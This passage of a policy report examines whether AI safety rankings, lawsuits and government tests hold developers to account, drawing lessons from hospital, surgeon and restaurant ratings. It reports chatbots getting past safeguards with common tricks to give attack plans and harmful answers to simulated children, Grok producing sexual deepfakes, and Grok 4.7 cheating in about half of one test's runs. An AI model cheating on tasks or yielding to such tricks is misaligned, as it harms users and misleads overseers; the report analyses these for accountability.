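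The safety reviewers found a similar contrast in how Meta treated employees. Its written whistleblowing policy was reasonably good, but Meta had also enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. A ranking based only on the policy would have rewarded Meta for protections that its conduct undermined.

All three companies thus changed something, but their responses were much less alike than the fact that they all published new safety frameworks would suggest. Whether a company keeps answering outsiders' questions seems a better early sign of how seriously it takes them than publishing a framework, and the ranking's publisher can observe it directly.

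### Telling a ranking's effect from other causes

When an AI company improves after a low rank, new laws are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI, and the European Union's AI Act also imposes safety duties. A company that publishes a safety framework shortly before a legal deadline would probably have done so without the ranking. The rankings may have influenced what lawmakers required, but that would be a different and slower effect than a company responding directly to its rank.

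The law can't fully explain the changes in grades, because companies facing similar laws moved in different directions. Meta and xAI are both American, both had a D in the winter, and both updated their frameworks before the summer, yet one rose and the other fell. Their low grades can't explain the difference either, since they were the same. The remaining explanations are mostly internal to the companies, such as who leads them and how much they spend on safety.

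The evidence that a ranking had an effect is stronger when developers made changes that no law required and that match what the ranking measured. The new disclosures in the 2024 transparency reports meet both conditions, since developers wrote them in response to the index. The repairs after Gender Shades also meet them. They closed the gap on the one task the auditors had tested but left a large gap on age.

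The effects of scandals and rankings are difficult to separate because both often concern the same fault. If Grok becomes better at refusing to make sexual images of real people, for example, xAI may be responding to reports about those images, to pressure from governments or to its failing grade for current harms. The order of events helps a little, because a fix begun after a scandal but before the next ranking can't be a response to that ranking. An earlier edition might still have contributed.

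Publishers could learn much more from an experiment. A publisher could test models from twelve developers, send each developer its own results, and publicly name six developers chosen at random. Six months later, it would test all twelve again with new questions. New laws and routine updates would affect both groups alike, so a larger improvement among the named developers would be good evidence that publicity had caused it. NewsGuard's switch from anonymous to named results is less useful because NewsGuard named every chatbot at once, leaving no unnamed group for comparison.

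Such an experiment would leave users of the six unnamed models without a public warning for six months, which might be acceptable for poor sourcing but not for help with weapons. The unnamed developers might also react to seeing their competitors in the news, as Kairos did, which would make publicity look less effective than it is. Even so, a dozen developers with a proper comparison group would provide clearly better evidence than five face analysis programs, two of which nobody had tested beforehand.

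## Whether users, buyers, courts and governments act on rankings

A developer that ignores its rank may still have to change if customers leave, a court rules against it or a government intervenes. Courts and governments considered evidence of AI failures during 2026, but that evidence was rarely a ranking.

### Users

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on covert tests of chatbots, uses usage statistics to identify the four most used platforms as of April 2026 as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Three months earlier, in January, the Anti-Defamation League had ranked Grok last of six models. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that there was also a global backlash that month when it became clear that people could use Grok to make realistic fake sexual images of others.

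The four most used platforms include both Grok, which often ranks low on safety, and Claude, which does well on most of the same lists, so safety ranks are probably not the main reason people choose a chatbot. They could still have some effect. Grok could have lost a large share of its users and still made the top four, and its low ranks for resistance to jailbreaks and for cheating came later in the year.

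To find out whether a ranking drives users away from a low-ranked chatbot, a researcher would need weekly usage figures for that chatbot and its competitors from before and after the ranking came out. A small effect would still be hard to see. Suppose a chatbot has 50 million weekly users, and that number normally varies by about 2% from week to week. If a ranking drove away 1% of them, the loss of half a million users would look like normal variation. Asking people why they switched might work better, as long as the survey also asked those who stayed whether they had heard of the ranking.

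Many people use the chatbot that comes with a social network, search engine or phone they already use, rather than choosing one, so rankings can't influence which chatbot they use.

Some users may prefer the model that fails. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that Grok's owners removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to bring a lagging product to tens of millions of new users. If Jones is right, weak safeguards attracted customers, and some of them would find a model more appealing if it ranked last for refusals. The people shown in fake images are often not Grok customers, so they can't respond by cancelling a subscription. Users have a stronger reason to act on accuracy rankings, because they get the wrong answers themselves.

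### Buyers

A company that buys an AI agent bears more of the cost when the agent fails, so one would expect it to take rankings more seriously. In August, Grok's list price was at least 60% below those of its closest competitors. On Gray Swan's test, Grok 4.7 cheated in about 50 more runs out of every 100 than GPT-6.2 Astra did. If a competitor's model costs $1 a task and Grok costs 40 cents, a buyer who chooses Grok would save about $1.20 for each extra task on which it cheated, much less than it usually costs to find and repair bad work. Gray Swan's scenarios leave room for cheating, so the difference in ordinary work is probably smaller. If it were a tenth as large, the saving would be about $12 per extra case, and Grok would still be a poor bargain for many companies.

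*No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), an article in the trade publication eWeek, advises purchasing and security teams to ask developers for current test results, independent tests where they exist, plans for handling incidents, and reasons for any major change to a safety commitment. It recommends using the index's company grades as a guide to how a company governs itself, not as a ranking of products, because a good grade doesn't show how a model will behave in a particular job.

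This is a sensible way to use a grade, because it gives the buyer a list of questions that a developer has to answer to win the contract. A large customer can therefore hold a developer to account under Bovens' definition, since it can demand an explanation, judge it and buy from another developer. But the public usually doesn't see the answers, and the fact that buyers are advised to ask doesn't show that many do.

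The US Department of Defense is one buyer that had comparative results on AI models. According to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database, the National Security Agency carried out a classified review of language models in November 2024. People familiar with the review said the agency found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Claude. The finding put off some parts of the Pentagon, but the department still planned to add Grok to GenAI.mil, its official AI platform, and a spokesman called xAI one of "America's national champion" AI companies.

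So a bad comparison with other models influenced some buyers. They had good reasons to take it seriously, because it came from an agency they trusted and concerned a risk that mattered to their work. A public ranking seldom has either advantage. The comparison still did not stop the department as a whole, perhaps because its leaders also wanted several American suppliers, or because a later version of Grok had fixed the problem. Because the review is secret, outsiders can't tell which, and xAI did not have to explain the findings in public.

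FAR.AI has proposed that governments require a minimum standard when they buy AI. This rule would have forced the department to settle the question openly, because officials could have bought a model that failed only by recording an exception and giving a reason.

### Courts

The clearest link between a published study and a court case concerns Grok's images. On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon filed separate lawsuits against SpaceX, X and the SpaceX subsidiary that develops Grok. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, cited a study by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse and was called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until autumn 2026. According to Willis (2026), in *Virginia sues SpaceX, Grok for AI-generated, nonconsensual sexualized images*, the study estimated that Grok created and posted about three million sexualised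 images on X between December 29, 2025, and January 8, 2026, or roughly 190 a minute. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

This study counts the output of one product without comparing it with any other, so it is not a failure ranking. That may make it more useful in court, because the states have to prove what these companies did, and another company's better record is at most part of the proof.

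The study also found that nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children were still visible in X posts a week or more after the researchers identified them. Some images that X had marked as removed were still accessible through a separate web address. The slow removal may matter more than the large totals, which show how far the harm had spread, because a company can blame its users for the images but controls the removals itself.

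Both states are suing under consumer protection law, which forbids businesses from misleading their customers. Virginia alleges that the companies misled millions of Virginians about Grok's safeguards and is seeking up to $2,500 per violation, according to Blair and Lewis (2026), in *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*. The possible penalty therefore depends on what counts as one violation, with a maximum of $2.5 million for a thousand violations and $2.5 billion for a million.

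A ranking could help with one part of Virginia's case. Jones alleges that the companies stripped out "industry-standard safeguards", which is a claim about what other developers do. A test that put the same requests to several image generators could show whether Grok's safeguards were weaker than the others'. Grok's existing low ranks would help less, because they come from tests of cheating, prejudice and help with attacks, not of fake sexual images. The defendants could also ask to see the questions and the marking, so a publisher that keeps its test items private might have trouble defending its results in court.

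Grok's developer told the Associated Press that such images have no place on X or in Grok, that it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police. The company could choose what to leave out of that press statement. In a lawsuit, it has to respond to specific allegations, and the states can demand documents and question its staff under oath. Whichever side wins, this holds the company to account much more than a reply to a journalist does.

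Oregon's case against OpenAI has a weaker link to published research. The state sued on November 17, 2026, seeking at least $2.035 billion. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of breaking consumer protection law by presenting ChatGPT as safe for children. The Center says that *Fake Friend*, one of its earlier reports on ChatGPT, is helping the state's case, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The state's announcement, the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026), cites "multiple studies" for its account of ChatGPT's harmful messages.

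The Center has an interest in claiming credit. Newsroom America's *Kerry Washington-Produced Documentary Tells Story Behind CCDH's Fight for Digital Accountability* (2026) summarises a press release in which the Center mentions the Grok lawsuits and then asks for support to expose more harm. Its claim about Grok is easy to believe, because Jones quoted the figures. But Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, gave OPB a different account of the OpenAI suit, saying it arose from incidents across the country and a concern that technology was outpacing consumer protection. *Fake Friend* may well have helped the state build its case without being the reason for it.

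Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over the danger to teenagers. OpenAI faces a claim for more than $2 billion even though it has some of the best results in the safety rankings, including first place in Gray Swan's cheating test. Prosecutors look for people who were harmed and promises that a company broke, so they have no reason to start with the company ranked last.

In *Safety Not Found*, published six days after Oregon sued, the Center tested ChatGPT against OpenAI's own promises about children. Researchers posing as children got harmful answers 41% of the time, and 82% of the time after using simple tricks to get around the safeguards. OpenAI had promised to notify parents when a child seemed to be in crisis, but it almost never did so in the tests. The percentages are open to dispute because the Center decided what counted as harmful, and simulated children may not behave like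 real ones. The missing notifications are harder to dispute because checking whether a parent received a message doesn't require a judgment about harm.

To prove deception under consumer protection law, a state has to show that what a company sells differs from what it tells its customers. *Safety Not Found* measures that difference directly, so it is more useful to the state than a ranking, which only compares companies with each other.

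The courts have not yet ruled on any of this. Virginia and Oregon sued nearly 11 months after the images that the study counted, and a verdict may take years. Developers will have replaced the models many times by then, but a court can still order lasting changes, such as the stronger safeguards Oregon wants from OpenAI.

Publishing such research can also bring trouble from a government. *We will not be silenced* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2026) responds to a federal judge's dismissal of a lawsuit by the group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed. Ahmed had asked the court to stop the federal government from detaining or deporting him because of his campaigning on online safety. Two months later, two state governments were publicly citing the group's findings. Researchers without American citizenship may well give Ahmed's case more weight than those citations when they decide whether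 to name a powerful company.

### Governments that test models

Legislators have used test results too. In October 2026, according to Newsroom America, Ahmed told New York's city council about research in which most of the chatbots tested had helped plan violent attacks. The council can question companies in public, but it has little power over how they build their models.

Senator Maggie Hassan asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, to describe how people could misuse commercial AI. Without telling the developers, GAO staff asked each of four AI platforms for help planning an attack, got past the safeguards with common techniques, and checked with experts that the plans were feasible. GAO dated its report October 16, 2026, and released it to the public on November 18.

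Kevin Walsh, who directed the work, cited safety as the reason for leaving out the prompts and attack details, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). It is less clear that safety justifies withholding which platform was which. All four produced a usable plan, so an attacker who learned which one was Platform A would not learn which one to avoid. The names would show which platform had helped with which kind of attack, but a determined attacker could find that out by trying the platforms.

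A better reason to withhold the names, whether or not GAO had it in mind, was that its tests could not support a meaningful ranking. GAO tested each platform once, and one success in one test is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 2.5% to 100%. The platforms also faced different scenarios. Readers would have ranked the four anyway if GAO had named them. Even without the names, Anthropic objected to the comparison between models.

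GAO named the four platforms and stated that all of them had failed, so no company could assume that the bad result belonged to somebody else, as anonymity usually allows. All four developers replied. Anthropic's comments take up about six pages of the report, OpenAI's four, Google's three and those of Grok's developer one. GAO also interviewed officials from each company. In 2024, by contrast, none of ten companies responded when a human rights group asked them about NewsGuard's anonymised audit. Developers probably made more effort to respond to GAO because it works for Congress, which can change the law, hold hearings and cut off government contracts.

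Some of the answers were informative. After GAO sent more than 300 prompts to one platform, the platform's developer pointed out that about a third of the replies were harmless, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something safer. Walsh accepted that the safeguards had often worked, but replied that GAO had still obtained the dangerous information it sought. This exchange is close to what Bovens means by accountability, because the developer gave its account and the investigator questioned it and passed judgement.

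All four companies said that their products had improved since the tests, but outsiders can't check whether a particular company has fixed a particular fault because GAO withheld the names. IBM's claim about its face analysis program shows why a retest is necessary. GAO could repeat its own tests, since it knows which platform is which. It could also publish the names and keep the methods private, as FAR.AI did, but it would first need to put every platform through the same scenarios several times.

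GAO can't fine a developer, and its report ends with observations rather than recommendations, so any consequences are up to Congress. Senator Hassan, who asked for the tests, has called for Congress to act. She is expected to lead the Senate's homeland security committee in the next Congress, which would let her call the four companies to a hearing.

Other parts of the US government test models with the developers' agreement. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release (Burg, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar arrangements under President Biden. The centre had already carried out 40 evaluations, according to BANG Premier's *Google, Microsoft and xAI Agree to US AI safety testing* (2026).

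xAI's decision to sign is notable, because in the same year it did not return the Future of Life Institute's survey. A developer gets something from working with a government that is also a customer and a possible regulator. It probably also faces less embarrassment, since a government tester doesn't have to publish a league table. The testers can find faults before anyone uses the model, which no public ranking does. But the public benefits only if the developer then fixes the faults, and outsiders have little way to check that it did.

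In August, the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced AI but decided not to release it. There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, especially those about weapons, but they don't apply to the general rules, such as which dangers the government tests for and how bad a result has to be before it acts. Without those rules, nobody outside can tell how demanding a standard a model had to meet to pass.

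### What the law makes public

Disclosure laws could fill some of these gaps. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks and what part outside evaluators played. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, but not to the public. New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. New York's law requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

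The European Union's AI Act gives regulators a larger role than the public. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They must give regulators detailed technical documents but can publish much less, mainly a summary of the training data.

None of the duties described here produces a ranking or the results needed to make one. The California and EU laws largely leave each developer to choose its own tests. One company might report how often its model refuses to help with biological weapons, and another how much its model speeds up a novice's lab work. Both could be obeying the law, but a reader couldn't tell which model was safer. GAO noted in October 2024 that a lack of standards for evaluation can make results difficult to interpret. A legislature could fix much of this by requiring every developer to publish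 its results on one common set of tests, along with any others it chooses.

Company report cards such as the Future of Life Institute's have to take developers' documents as truthful, and the laws make that assumption a little safer. California's act forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a lie in a safety framework would also give investors and customers grounds to sue.

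By September 2026 the EU had also designated ChatGPT as a Very Large Online Search Engine under its Digital Services Act, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Regulating ChatGPT Under the DSA* (2026). The designation is based on usage and applies to search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It requires the company to assess its service's risks every year, undergo an independent audit, publish reports on both, and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

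This comes close to what Raji and colleagues asked for, with a right of access for outsiders and a regulator who can punish. Developers of popular chatbots can't opt out, as they can with a ranking. But the audited company pays its own auditor, an arrangement that produced less accurate results in the trial of environmental audits.

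## What published rankings did in other industries

AI rankings are too new for anyone to have measured their effects well. Hospitals, restaurants, polluting companies and law schools have had published ratings for decades, and some researchers have compared organisations on a public list with similar ones that were not. The listed organisations often responded to the publicity, but sometimes they improved their scores more than the service they provided.

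### Hospitals in Wisconsin

In autumn 2001, the Alliance, a group of employers around Madison, Wisconsin, published a safety report on 24 hospitals. It rated each hospital as better, as expected or worse than expected on deaths and complications in areas such as heart and maternity care, allowing for how ill the patients were. The Alliance listed the hospitals in order of performance, put the report in the local newspaper and had copies sent to employees' homes.

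*Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) describes an experiment built around this report. The researchers randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own results or no report.

This comparison comes closest to testing the effect of publicity. A hospital may improve just from learning that it has a problem, but the private group learned nearly as much about its own performance as the public group did, so a difference between them should come from publication. The Gender Shades follow-up had no such comparison.

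The table gives the results for maternity care, where scores varied most. The last row comes from *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005), which followed the hospitals for two years.

| Result | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities under way after nine months, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Low-scoring hospitals working to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
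| Low-scoring hospitals that still scored low after two years | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds of 15 | Almost two-thirds of 12 |

At least a third of the low scorers improved without any publicity, partly because an unusually bad period is seldom followed by another. In a simple before-and-after study, seven improvements would have appeared to result from the public report, but about three of them would probably have happened anyway. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the public and private groups about 3% of the time.

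A second analysis, which adjusted for hospital size, weakens the result. In it, the public and private groups improved by about the same amount, and both did better than the hospitals with no report. The two analyses differed mainly because of one large regional hospital, the only one in the public group whose rating fell. Without it, the public group again improved the most. But excluding an inconvenient hospital after seeing the results is not very convincing, especially since a large hospital presumably cares about its reputation too. The public group was also not random, since its hospitals were all in the Alliance's area, where employers may already have made them more attentive to quality.

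Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays and found no shift in market share toward the better hospitals. People who knew of the report remembered which hospitals had done badly, but shortly after publication only 4% of them had used it to choose or recommend a hospital. The hospitals had expected the report to affect their public image rather than their market share. Reputation therefore seems to have driven the improvement.

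Managers at hospitals with public reports rated the report's validity lower than managers at hospitals with private reports did, and those at the lowest-scoring hospitals rated it lowest. Yet the hospitals with public reports did the most to improve. An AI developer that dismisses a ranking in the press may likewise be fixing the fault, so its public reaction doesn't reliably predict what it will do.

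Other research on health care has also mostly found that publicity increases effort. The Hospitalist, a medical publication, counts nearly a dozen studies that fairly consistently found more improvement work after public reporting. A review, *Public reporting of provider performance*, describes the effects as real but small. They may be small partly because most early reports labelled the large majority of hospitals and doctors "average", which gave few of them reason to be embarrassed.

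### Heart surgeons and sicker patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published similar figures from November 1992. Several studies of New York credited its report cards with large improvements in care. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) offer another explanation in *Is More Information Better?*, that surgeons had begun operating on healthier people.

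Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 fairly healthy patients, of whom 2% die, and 20 very ill ones, of whom 10% die. The overall death rate is 3.6%. If the surgeon turns away the very ill patients, the rate falls to 2%, although the surgery is no safer. Both states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see things about a patient that the state's database doesn't record.

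Dranove and colleagues therefore studied about 1.8 million older Americans who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals have little control over which heart attack patients they receive, because a heart attack is an emergency. The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

Bypass patients in the two states became roughly 4% to 5% healthier relative to those elsewhere, measured by the hospital care they had needed in the previous year, but heart attack patients as a whole did not become healthier. Among the sicker heart attack patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from about 9%. The healthier ones had more bypass operations but gained little from them.

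When the researchers counted only people who had bypass surgery, as earlier studies had done, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. The report cards therefore looked like a success among the patients surgeons chose to operate on, even though they looked like a failure when the count included everyone who might have needed surgery.

Only two states published these report cards, so some other change in both could have affected the study's results, although the harm to sicker patients also appeared in a comparison with just three neighbouring states. The study also covers only the first few years, and surgeons may have improved their skills later. But Dranove and colleagues cite a survey that supports the main finding, in which 63% of heart surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. The report cards also had one good effect, since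 more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals.

An AI developer could likewise improve its score by changing what gets counted rather than by making its model better at the job. Developers have less room to do this in most AI rankings than the surgeons had, because the publisher chooses the questions and gives every model the same ones. But a model can still decline the hardest tasks, such as the most difficult articles in Vectara's test. This would leave users with difficult questions worse off, as it did the sickest patients.

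Dranove and colleagues suggest that report cards should cover everyone with an illness, not only those who have a particular operation. The equivalent for AI is to count every question, including those a model declines to answer, as Artificial Analysis does in its knowledge test.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection on a card in the window. The cards began to appear in January 1998, although some cities in the county did not require them until later.

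In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, an early version of their 2003 paper, Jin and Leslie found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Once the cards were in use, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, though hygiene scores had made no difference to revenue before. Hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses fell by 20%.

The fall in hospital admissions mattered most, because inspection scores can rise without kitchens getting any cleaner. Inspectors might have become more generous once a bad grade could drive customers away. Jin and Leslie used the admissions figures to argue that hygiene had really improved.

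Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found another explanation for those figures. Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which peaked around 1994 and was apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs from a single ranch. Jin and Leslie used figures starting in 1995 to compare Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which had escaped the outbreak. The end of the outbreak could therefore explain the apparent effect of the cards.

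To test this, Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation for the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. It showed about the same benefit, although none of them had changed its grading. In Orange County, which had no restaurant grades, the rate of reported salmonella cases fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles still fell relative to central and northern California, and suggested that the cards might also have improved hygiene in the rest of southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the decline had begun years before the cards and was about as steep across ten counties. The outbreak is the much better explanation, because cards in Los Angeles are unlikely to have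 cut illness just as quickly more than 100 miles away.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still good reason to think diners paid attention to the grades. But without the health result, nobody can tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens rather than more lenient inspectors. The Transparency Policy Project, a website about disclosure rules, notes that researchers later found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

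Nobody rechecked the original health finding for almost 15 years, and it had great influence in that time. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading after its publication, and officials or commentators cited it in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified. Governments that want to make AI developers display safety grades should probably ask for more than one encouraging study.

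### Polluters and law schools

KLD Research & Analytics rated companies' environmental records for investors who wanted to avoid polluters. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) expected poor ratings to prompt the most improvement, especially at companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. Their earlier version, *Shamed and Able* (2007), studied more than 650 American companies around the time a rating agency widened its coverage. Poorly rated companies that could improve cheaply improved the most. A summary from Boston College adds that companies in highly regulated industries were also more likely to improve, perhaps because they feared a bad rating would attract a regulator's attention.

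Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters* describes a study by Sharkey and Bromley in which companies with poor ratings tended to cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none. The comparison with unrated companies is important because a company that gets a poor rating after an unusually dirty year will often look better the next year anyway.

A good rating may have the opposite effect. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports on a study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, which found that companies with favourable ratings went on to do worse. A ranking could therefore improve the companies at the bottom while those at the top relax. Anthropic fits this pattern, since it kept first place in the AI Safety Index after weakening its promise to pause development, but one company is little evidence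 of a general effect.

The magazine U.S. News & World Report publishes an annual ranking of American law schools that has become too important for the schools to ignore. *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) uses this ranking to study reactivity, the tendency of people to change their behaviour because someone is measuring it. The paper describes two ways this happens.

Rankings can affect law schools in two ways. The first is through a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose two schools are equally good, but luck puts one ten places lower. If the best applicants then choose the other school, a real gap will open between them. The second is through commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of a single thing. A school that trains good rural lawyers and one that sends its graduates to large city firms become number 60 and number 40, and it gets harder to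 justify spending on anything the formula leaves out.

In a related article, the two sociologists drew on interviews with 137 law school administrators and teachers. According to ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says*, they found that most schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their rank and that many spent heavily to raise it. Interviews are good evidence of how administrators reacted to a ranking, but they can't show how schools would have behaved without one.

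If ranking last on safety leads an AI developer's safety researchers to leave for a company with a better reputation, the developer's next model may well be worse. The departures might push managers to act, but they also remove the people who would fix the problems.

### When publication helps, and whether AI fits

In their influential 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that useful disclosure is simple and available when people make a decision, as Ho and colleagues explain. Their model was restaurant grading in Los Angeles, so part of their evidence is now in doubt. Other studies support these two conditions and suggest three more: people can switch easily, improvement is cheap, and an independent party keeps measuring.

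Hibbard and colleagues think a report must make it immediately obvious who did best and worst. AI rankings do this, but they often place one model above another when chance could explain the gap. The Wisconsin report combined an ordered list with three broad ratings. Publishers of AI rankings could use similar bands, which would still show differences as large as 0.8% versus 62.8% on Gray Swan's cheating test. A harder problem is that different AI rankings put different models last, so a user who looks at several may not know which to follow.

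Diners see a restaurant's hygiene card before they decide to go in. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning cut them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one became less likely to get another. AI rankings mostly appear on their publishers' own websites, so someone who opens Grok inside X is unlikely to see one. Business buyers are better placed because Artificial Analysis publishes safety scores as well as prices and measures of ability.

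Most people can try another chatbot in a minute. Changing hospitals in Wisconsin was much harder, because doctors usually worked with only one. Switching is also harder for a company that has built its software around one AI model, because it must test everything again. But the Wisconsin hospitals improved without losing patients, so switching may matter less than reputation. Reputation may put less pressure on some AI developers than it did on the hospitals. None of the hospitals in the Alliance's area was run for profit, and they relied partly on donations. A developer that attracts customers by advertising weak safeguards, as Virginia accuses Grok's owners of doing, may not be embarrassed by a low safety rank.

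The condition that improvement be easy holds for some faults more than others. A developer with weak safeguards can copy defences that its rivals already use. Stopping an agent from cheating on tasks nobody has thought to test is probably much harder. Even when fixing a fault is practical, training the model to pass the test may be easier. The heart surgeons likewise found it easier to choose healthier patients than to improve their surgery.

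The Wisconsin hospitals expected another report within about two years, and although it never came, expecting it may have been enough to keep them working to improve. AI publishers do fairly well at repeated, independent measurement, since several update their rankings every few months and can test a model without the developer's help. Company report cards are less independent because they rely heavily on developers' own documents.

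Researchers lack a good record of harm, separate from the tests, against which to check AI rankings. Hibbard and colleagues could check whether mothers had fewer complications, and Ho and colleagues could use illness reports that the law required from doctors and laboratories. The incident reports that California requires from large AI developers are not public. If Grok's cheating rate fell from 50.9% to 10% next year, outsiders would have no comparable way to check whether its users had suffered less harm.
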